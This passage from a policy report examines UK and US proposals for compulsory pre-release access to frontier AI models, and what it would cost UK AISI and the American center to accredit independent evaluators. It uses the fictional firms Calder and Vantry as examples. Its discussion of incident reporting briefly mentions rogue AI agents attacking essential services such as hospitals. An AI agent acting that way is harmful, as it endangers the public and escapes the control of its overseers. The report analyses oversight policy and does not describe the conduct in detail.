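In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan confirmed that scientists at the institute were "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers, at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of developers the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland, to keep its early access.

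Press accounts say testing "resumed", but Narayan used the word "retain". The Indian Express points out that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. The only model Narayan named came from Google, whereas the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement is good evidence that UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October, but it does not establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1, or when it received any model.

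Narayan told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was nonetheless very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

If Calder had been waiting for UK AISI to introduce it to Anthropic that September, the introduction would not have come, and no British official could have told it when to try again.

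### Lord Holmes's bill and the superintelligence bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, first introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. That version would require ministers to create an AI Authority, whose functions would include accrediting independent AI auditors. UK AISI would have no special role. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let the accredited auditors examine its processes and systems. The bill combines accreditation with compelled access, and of the British proposals it comes closest to what Calder would want.

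The duty is far too broad for its purpose. It covers both a developer training a frontier model and a hairdresser whose booking software has a chatbot, and it leaves ministers to distinguish between them in regulations. The Authority would also have to accredit auditors for every kind of AI, though it could limit each firm's accreditation to a narrow scope, as UKAS does.

Others in Parliament have made a more general case for AI legislation. On 4 June 2026, one speaker called for responsible AI officers in companies, labelling to deal with the unpaid use of creative work, and public engagement (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

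Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has a bill in the Commons to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq, it defines the banned systems by their ability to cause serious damage to UK security, and would let the government monitor and restrict their "precursors". Someone would have to measure a model's abilities before a minister could call it a precursor, so the bill depends on testers with access to unreleased models at least as much as Holmes's bill does. A court would want to know why it should trust those testers. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. It did not have government support, and private members' bills seldom become law without it.

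### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, which published a report on AI in September. The committee found that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily and that regulators cannot test a system before its release or prevent the release. According to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, it recommended a single independent oversight body with a statutory basis, which would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, oversee AI companies and impose sanctions. The law would place heavier duties on riskier systems, require everyone in the supply chain to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques.

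None of the powers in that account would let the body approve evaluators. It could partly achieve this through its codes, by stating what a competent test involves and who may carry it out. UKAS could then accredit firms against the code. That would suit Calder reasonably well. Whether Vantry had to give Calder access would depend on how the bill worded the duty to check for risks, since a developer can do its own checks.

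The committee's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. Its report also covers loss of control and, as Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes, cites OpenAI's July incident. A single body for all of this would spare companies much confusion. But it would probably supervise frontier testing weakly in its early years, because complaints about automated decisions would arrive every day and a dangerous new model only every few months.

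### A regulator separate from UK AISI

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had struggled to get a meeting with the institute in the summer, published the most detailed proposal on 18 November. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and the third is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

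The MPs praise UK AISI's work but say that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last problem gets too little attention elsewhere. Even if Vantry gave UK AISI everything it asked for, and the institute concluded that the model was dangerous, Vantry could still release it the next day.

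According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee recommended that the government introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and appoint a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could make developers submit their safety claims to an independent check. It could also temporarily halt high-risk training runs and tests, delay or ban a release, and take a service offline if nobody can control its risks. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, using technical evidence from UK AISI, and the regulator would enforce their decisions.

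Suppose Vantry is training a model that the law designates as high-risk. Vantry would have to support with evidence its claim that the model can't help an amateur break into a bank, and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". If Calder's hacking test showed that the claim was false, the regulator could hold up the release until Vantry fixed the safeguards. Giving the model new tools later could trigger another assessment. The committee also wants these rules to apply during development, which would avoid the argument in Brussels over whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

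SCL's account of the recommendations does not name an accreditor. The regulator would have to vet evaluators or appoint someone else to do so, because it cannot require independent verification without deciding whose verification counts. It could ask UKAS to accredit laboratories and UK AISI to help write the criteria, which would require few new institutions or procedures. If the bill did not provide for vetting, Vantry could hire the most lenient firm and present the firm's report as independent verification, much as it could under the White House Accord.

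"Meaningful access" also needs a definition. The EU started with a similarly loose phrase and took until July 2026 to specify that access could include a model's weights and the systems that host it. British drafters could copy that list. They would also have to decide whether UK AISI counts as an independent evaluator. If it doesn't, private firms would have a legal right to examine Vantry's model while the institute would still need an invitation. The American June draft would leave CAISI in the same odd position.

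The committee heard evidence that supports verifying safety claims separately. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but they apply different thresholds and each judges whether its own system meets them. The MPs also see British testing and assurance as an export industry. Foreign clients would be more likely to buy from Calder if a regulator in its home country relied on its work.

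### Whether the institute should hold the powers itself

The obvious alternative is to give UK AISI the power to demand access to models. Its staff already know what to ask for, while a second body would have to recruit people who do.

The best argument against a statute is that developers are more open with testers who can't punish them. De Zoete attributes the institute's access to "trusted relationships". Under a voluntary agreement, an engineer at Vantry can mention over lunch that a safeguard keeps failing in long conversations, and the testers can investigate. If the testers could fine Vantry, its lawyers would handle their questions and answer only those the statute required them to. The record up to the summer supports this argument. UK AISI had access to Mythos before its release without any legal power, whereas the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it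 could test the model.

However, trust between Vantry and UK AISI did not help in September, because the reported obstacle was the White House. De Zoete's staff had no access to Anthropic's newest model, even though they were still talking to the company every day. Access requires goodwill from the developer, the developer's government and, since the institute's funding and remit depend on ministers, the UK government of the day.

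Separation is meant to preserve the institute's good relations by giving the power to a regulator. It works only if the law settles what UK AISI may tell that regulator. If the institute must pass on whatever it learns, Vantry will still treat its staff as inspectors and involve lawyers. If it may pass on nothing, the regulator will have to find out for itself what the institute already knows.

The committee's division of labour suggests a solution. On SCL's account, the institute's evidence goes to ministers who are deciding which risks to accept in general, while compulsory verification by independent evaluators gives the regulator the facts about a particular model. Vantry could then talk freely to UK AISI without its words appearing in an enforcement notice. The law would need an exception for imminent danger, since no minister could defend an institute that knew a model was about to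 cause a disaster and kept quiet. Vantry would know about the exception and might withhold exactly the information it covered, but that risk seems acceptable.

*AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, reports that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements but voice concerns about new systems in private, and that many of them want more government intervention. The column names none of them, so it is hard to know how many hold this view. If the report is right, some of the people best placed to judge voluntary testing think it is not enough, and their contracts stop them from saying so publicly.

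Separation would also help with vetting, because UK AISI would compete with the evaluators it approved, whereas a regulator that does no testing would not. An evaluator that lost its approval could appeal against a decision with a clear legal basis.

### Reaching a developer abroad

The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it.

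At the Labour Party conference, Narayan claimed that the UK had effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but a developer with the right licences may go ahead. The argument also does little to support Narayan's case against a bill. If few frontier models will be trained in Britain, British safety depends on models trained elsewhere, and UK copyright law does nothing about those.

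Parliament can legislate for foreign companies that serve British users, as it did in the Online Safety Act 2023, but such laws can be hard to enforce. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its request for information, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. A large AI developer with British offices and customers would have more to lose by refusing. It could also launch elsewhere instead of complying, a threat that carries more weight against the UK than against the whole EU.

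However, a law tied to the British market would not have given the UK access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released the model only to American organisations, so a regulator would have had no British release to attach conditions to. To cover that case, Parliament would have to demand access to models that a company uses or sells only abroad, on the ground that it does other business in Britain. Such a law would be aggressive, and an American administration that wants to see the models first would resist it.

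British law could change the developer's incentives when the other government has only made a request. If the White House asked Vantry to wait and British law barred Vantry from launching in Britain before testing, Vantry would have a commercial reason to press Washington for a quick review. If Washington issued a binding order instead, Vantry would have to obey it, and British users would go without the model until the two governments reached an agreement.

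Chinese developers present a different problem, because many publish their models' weights. UK AISI can download and test those models without permission, but no regulator can recall them after publication. The committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, but a Chinese developer with no British business would have little reason to follow them.

Jurisdiction therefore limits what a statute could achieve, but the institute would still be better placed if companies that sell in Britain had a legal duty. These companies include most of the American developers whose models it tests.

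### What the government has said

Narayan told the party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The government was also exploring whether to strengthen parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. Any changes would concern serious AI incidents and near misses, particularly those affecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and would not give anyone a right to test a model.

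He also spoke of making Britain strong in "AI verification", drawing on its history of semiconductor design. He seemed to mean technical methods of checking what AI systems are doing, and he did not connect this with approving evaluators.

In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises the announcement for containing no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration, and the duty might fall on the operators of essential services that were attacked rather than on the companies whose agents attacked them. She is right about the text. In Narayan's defence, an amendment to a bill already halfway through Parliament can become law before a new AI bill could get a first debate.

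The government has been firmer in rejecting a power to shut AI systems down in an emergency. Al Bayan's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "مفتاح الطوارئ" لإيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports the Cabinet Office's reasoning that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is a fair point about a shutdown but a poor argument against a power to inspect, because what UK testers learn about a model also applies abroad, and the developer can fix the fault for everyone.

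On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants governments to agree during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. One is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also asked developers to be transparent, offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

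The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. If they describe how to run a dangerous-capability test, UKAS could assess Calder against a method that several governments recognise. If they only list principles, an accreditor will have little to assess evaluators against.

Governments usually reply to committee reports within two months, so the reply to the business committee is due in mid-January 2027. The reply to the human rights committee was due in November, but the government does not appear to have published one by early December. Burnham has accepted that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, but he has not said who would decide which experts qualify, and for now he is asking developers to give them access.

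## Late 2026: whether the institutes have the money and staff to vet evaluators

Burnham wants independent experts to check AI developers, and under the White House Accord, developers are expected to commission independent assessments, so somebody will have to decide which experts are qualified. UK AISI and its American counterpart are the obvious candidates because their staff know how the tests work. On fairly modest assumptions, vetting twenty small firms would take about three full-time staff and a little over £1 million a year. UK AISI could easily afford that, but the American center, which has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget and no permanent director, would struggle. Independence is a problem for both, since they would be judging firms that they fund, recruit from or work beside.

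### The work involved

The first task is to write criteria for what a firm must show before anyone relies on its tests. This is hardest for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent evaluation, says there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), he gives the example of an agent that books a flight, where a test that checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake made along the way. The criteria would therefore have to require the fictional firm Calder to record and study every step an agent takes, and staff would have to revise the criteria as practice changed.

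Staff then have to check each applicant's competence, security and independence, repeat the assessment every few years, hear appeals from firms they turn down, and remove firms that no longer qualify.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would give the center most of these jobs, including periodic relicensing. Its section on auditors has no appeal procedure, so a firm that lost its licence would presumably go to federal court, and the center would need lawyers to defend its decision.

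Only the competence check needs people who understand frontier models. The rest is work for security inspectors, accountants, lawyers and administrators. Both institutes hired mainly to test models, so their headcounts overstate how ready they are to vet evaluators.

### UK AISI has the money

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. The June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

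The Budget on 28 October 2026 added another £120 million, but the published accounts do not give the period. The money would nearly double the institute's annual budget if spread over two years, but raise it by less than half if spread over four. The trade association techUK had asked for the increase, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls it a "welcome win". AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* presents the money as a response to security threats. Neither account mentions approving evaluators.

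The same Budget will make specialists harder to hire. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. Both will look for people who can test what a model does, and so will the evaluators.

There is also some reason to doubt how well the institute is administered. The Business and Trade Committee complained that when the institute finally answered the MPs who had asked for a meeting in July, it offered a date in the parliamentary recess. An accreditor that handled appeals this way could face legal challenges. But the delay coincided with Burnham's reorganisation of Whitehall, so it may not be typical of how the institute works.

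### The American center has neither the money nor a director

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer spreads the loan over two years and puts this year's total at about $15 million. The British institute's budget is almost six times CAISI's in Transformer's comparison and about eight times in the Associated Press's, because Transformer counts the loan. A two-year loan is a poor basis for an accreditation scheme, which would have to last much longer.

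Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the center's staff, suggesting the center has a few dozen people. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. But OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the center found. The comparison may be unfair because the center does some of its testing in secret, but outsiders have little other evidence.

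The center has had three leaders since April. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while also running NIST.

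The center may now lose more of its senior staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration plans to move three senior officials to the White House. They might continue similar work there, but three is a lot for an office of this size to lose, even if it had no evaluators to vet.

The center stopped publishing its assessments in June, according to Transformer, which would be a particular handicap for an accreditor. Developers and the public need to see the criteria, the list of approved firms and the reasons for removing a firm. If political superiors can stop the center from publishing what it finds about a model, they could presumably stop it from explaining why Calder lost its approval. The Associated Press reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped.

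### What Congress has offered

H.R. 9363 would give the center a statutory basis but no regulatory powers, and would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation only permits later spending.

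Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need. Transformer's sources instead attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that caps how much a bill can authorise, which at the time was $20 million for the center. Both explanations may be true, and either way the $20 million doesn't seem to reflect a judgement about how much work the center has.

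Recruitment may matter more than the total. The House Science Committee's text lets the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal civil service pay rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. That cap is generous for a government job but well below what a leading researcher can earn at a frontier developer. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress that the people who can evaluate models could easily earn more in the private sector. He would like to bring them in for "tours of duty".

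Tours of duty suit testing better than accreditation, because testing benefits from a newcomer's current knowledge. If Calder comes up for re-assessment every two years, the specialist who approved it may have left, and the next one will have to learn the case. The first specialist may also hope to work for Calder next, which would be a conflict of interest.

The June draft by the U.S. House of Representatives is far more generous. It would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, set no limit on the number of specialists the center could hire at the higher pay, and remove an existing limit of 15 on such appointments at NIST. The center could also recover its costs by charging fees to licensed auditors and large developers, and could spend those fees without waiting for Congress. That would protect it from a hostile appropriations committee. But if the center needed auditors'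 fees, it would have some reason to keep licensing auditors that barely qualify. Charging most of the cost to developers would reduce that risk.

The $100 million would have to cover more than licensing. Under the draft, the center would also receive reports of safety incidents, review every audit and continue its own research and testing.

### How existing schemes divide the cost

NIST's laboratory accreditation programme and UKAS both charge the organisations they assess, and neither keeps experts on hand for every subject. Most of their difficulty comes when they start in a new field, as the long waits for weapons testing and ISO/IEC 42001 showed. But both already have forms, trained lead assessors, complaint procedures and secure records, which UK AISI or the center would have to develop.

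FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for assessing the security of cloud services, works differently. It has relied on private assessors, which cloud companies choose and pay. A private accreditor, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), checks the assessors against the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020. The government keeps a central office and decides whether to rely on the results. This saves public money but, as with voting machines, leaves the assessors dependent on the companies they examine.

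Cloud companies have complained for years about how long the government's FedRAMP review takes, and that review involves far more than approving assessors. The center would probably face similar delays with AI, because a list of competent firms achieves little unless someone reads their reports.

### An estimate for twenty evaluators

Suppose an institute vets twenty firms of about Calder's size, each seeking approval for one kind of test. A full-time assessor can give the programme 200 days a year and costs £1,200 a day, including pay, pension, office and secure equipment. That comes to £240,000 a year, which is high for a public body because some assessors could work for a developer instead.

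Assessing Calder for the first time takes 30 days of work. Staff spend four days reading its methods and records and three days on its ownership and income. Three assessors, one of them a specialist in hacking tests, then visit for three days each, and a specialist spends six days repeating Calder's test on a model whose weights are public. Following up faults, writing the report and making the decision take another eight days. Re-assessment takes only 20 days because staff already know the firm.

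| Task | Days in the first two years | Days in each later two years |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria, then keep them current | 400 | 200 |
| Assess 20 firms, at 30 days each and later 20 | 600 | 400 |
| Check changes in owners, clients and staff, at 3 days per firm per year | 60, because firms join gradually | 120 |
| Handle appeals and removals, at two cases a year and 20 days each | 80 | 80 |
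| Total | 1,140 | 800 |

The programme would need almost three full-time people at first and two later. Their time would cost £1.37 million over the first two years. Computing, legal advice, secure records and administration would add £500,000 a year, bringing the two-year total to about £2.4 million, or £1.2 million a year. After that, the programme would cost just under £1 million a year.

These day counts are guesses, and the time needed per firm is the least certain. An evaluator who covers only hacking is easier to assess, but under the June draft, an auditor would have to cover every category of catastrophic risk. If that tripled the time for each first assessment, the programme would need about six people and £1.9 million a year.

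| Annual budget | Share needed, one kind of test per firm | Share needed, if assessments take three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, £66 million | 2% | 3% |
| The center today, $10 million | 16% | 25% |
| The center under H.R. 9363, $20 million | 8% | 13% |
| The center under the June draft, $100 million | 2% | 3% |

(The American shares assume an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound and the same costs in both countries. Pay is probably higher in Washington, which would make the center's position worse.)

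At $10 million a year, the center could vet evaluators only by cutting a noticeable part of its testing. At $20 million it could probably do both, if Congress appropriated the full amount and didn't assign it other duties.

Timing could make the estimate wrong even where the budget is adequate. If a law required developers to hire approved auditors by a certain date, most of the twenty firms would apply in the first year. The institute would need five people that year to write the criteria and assess every applicant, and it would be recruiting them while still working out what to require of the firms.

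Specialists would be scarce too, although the estimate requires few of them. Calder's first assessment takes nine days of a hacking specialist's time, so assessing twenty firms takes 180 days over two years, less than half of one person's time. But if the fictional developer Vantry sends the institute an unreleased model and allows a week for testing, the specialist will be needed there, and Calder's visit will wait. The institute would usually put the model first, and rightly, since a dangerous model can do more harm in a week than a late certificate can. An institute that took vetting seriously would need specialists who could not be moved to other work.

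Reviewing the auditors' reports would take more staff time. If ten large developers each had two audits a year, and each report took ten days to review, the center would need another full-time person. Repeating one disputed audit could take more time than approving the firm that did it.

Charging each of the twenty firms £36,000 for its own first assessment would raise £720,000, about 30% of the cost of the first two years. Recovering the full cost would mean charging Calder, which has fifteen people, almost £120,000 over two years. That would be a significant expense for Calder but not for a large consultancy, so full cost recovery would tend to drive out the small specialists that the scheme exists to encourage. With only twenty firms to share the fixed costs, either the government or the developers should pay most of them.

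Even so, vetting uses public money efficiently. Three officials could check the competence of twenty firms with fifteen people each, or 300 people in all. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the largest developers hire their own evaluators. Checking those evaluators would be a sensible role for a center too small to test every model itself.

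### Judging firms the institute funds, hires from and works beside

UK AISI has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, and its founding paper promised to support existing evaluation companies. Funding evaluators could make the institute's decisions about approving them look biased, even if they were correct. Suppose Calder had built its hacking test with one of those grants. If the institute approved Calder, a rival could say that it was endorsing its own investment. If it refused, it would be admitting that it had funded poor work.

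The institute also publishes free software for running evaluations, including a widely used tool called Inspect. Its staff would find it easier to assess a firm that used Inspect, because they know how the tool records a test. If they wrote the criteria around their own tools, they might unintentionally disadvantage a firm with a better but unfamiliar method.

Recruitment creates another set of ties. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute needed that experience, which few people elsewhere have. But Calder might have been founded by the chief scientist's former colleagues, or might have published a harsh finding about a model that an assessor helped to build. A large organisation can usually solve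 this by requiring staff to declare such ties and stay out of the decision. The American center has a few dozen people, so its only hacking specialist might be the one with the conflict.

The institute has a more awkward conflict when it tests the same models as Calder, because Calder might find something the institute missed. UKAS avoids this conflict because it is not allowed to offer the services it accredits.

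Both institutes also depend on developers for access to models. Vantry could hint that it would share less if an institute approved an evaluator that had embarrassed the company. The institute might resist, but it would have to weigh approving one small firm against keeping early access to Vantry's next model. A statute that compelled access would remove most of this pressure.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, the Associated Press reports. The British biosecurity initiative will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. Neither is evidence of improper influence, since the request was reasonable and the initiative is separate from UK AISI. Still, an accreditor would find it harder to look independent if its budget depended on the goodwill of the companies that hire the firms it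 accredits.

The remaining worry is political pressure, because the center reportedly answers to the White House. After Burns's removal, a firm that Anthropic had hired, or one whose founders used to work there, might reasonably wonder whether it would get a fair hearing. In Britain, Leung, one of UK AISI's leaders, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. That gives the institute useful influence, but it might worry an evaluator that had criticised government policy.

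In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that this problem goes beyond one administration because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies generally. They want Congress to create a clearinghouse, funded by fees from companies that opt in, to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Because the fees are voluntary, the plan has the same weakness as a private clearinghouse, which developers can leave.

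### A separate unit or an existing accreditor

Defenders of a role for the institutes can reply that organisations routinely handle conflicts like these. An institute could put vetting in a separate unit with its own budget, staff who do no testing, and a head whom the director could not overrule on individual cases. NIST already runs both laboratories and an accreditation programme. Barring the unit's staff from joining an evaluator for a year or two after assessing it would deal with much of the recruitment problem, though it would also make the jobs harder to fill.

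Separating the roles internally would work reasonably well in UK AISI, which has enough staff. It would be harder in the American center, which has only a few dozen people, and the center's separation from the rest of NIST is weak at the top because Raman runs both. If the center asked NIST's accreditation programme to assess evaluators, Raman would for now be responsible for both the accreditor and the center, which tests the same models as the accredited firms. Internal separation also doesn't protect either unit from pressure from a minister or the White House, who have authority over both.

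Delegating to an existing accreditor answers more of the objections. If UK AISI only wrote the criteria and lent specialists to UKAS, its estimated share of the work over the first two years would fall from 1,140 days to 580, which is the work of about one and a half people. After that, it would need less than one. UKAS already has the inspectors and administrators that the institute lacks.

Whoever writes the criteria and supplies the specialists would still have some influence on the result. UKAS could limit this by also drawing specialists from universities and the National Physical Laboratory, and by relying on proficiency tests. If Calder did well in such a test, a UK AISI assessor who rated its methods poorly would have to explain why.

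In the United States, a private accreditor such as ANAB or A2LA would give evaluators more distance from the White House than NIST could. The center would then need only a few specialists to advise the accreditor, and it could probably spare them even on $10 million a year. But the center would still need permission to publish the criteria.
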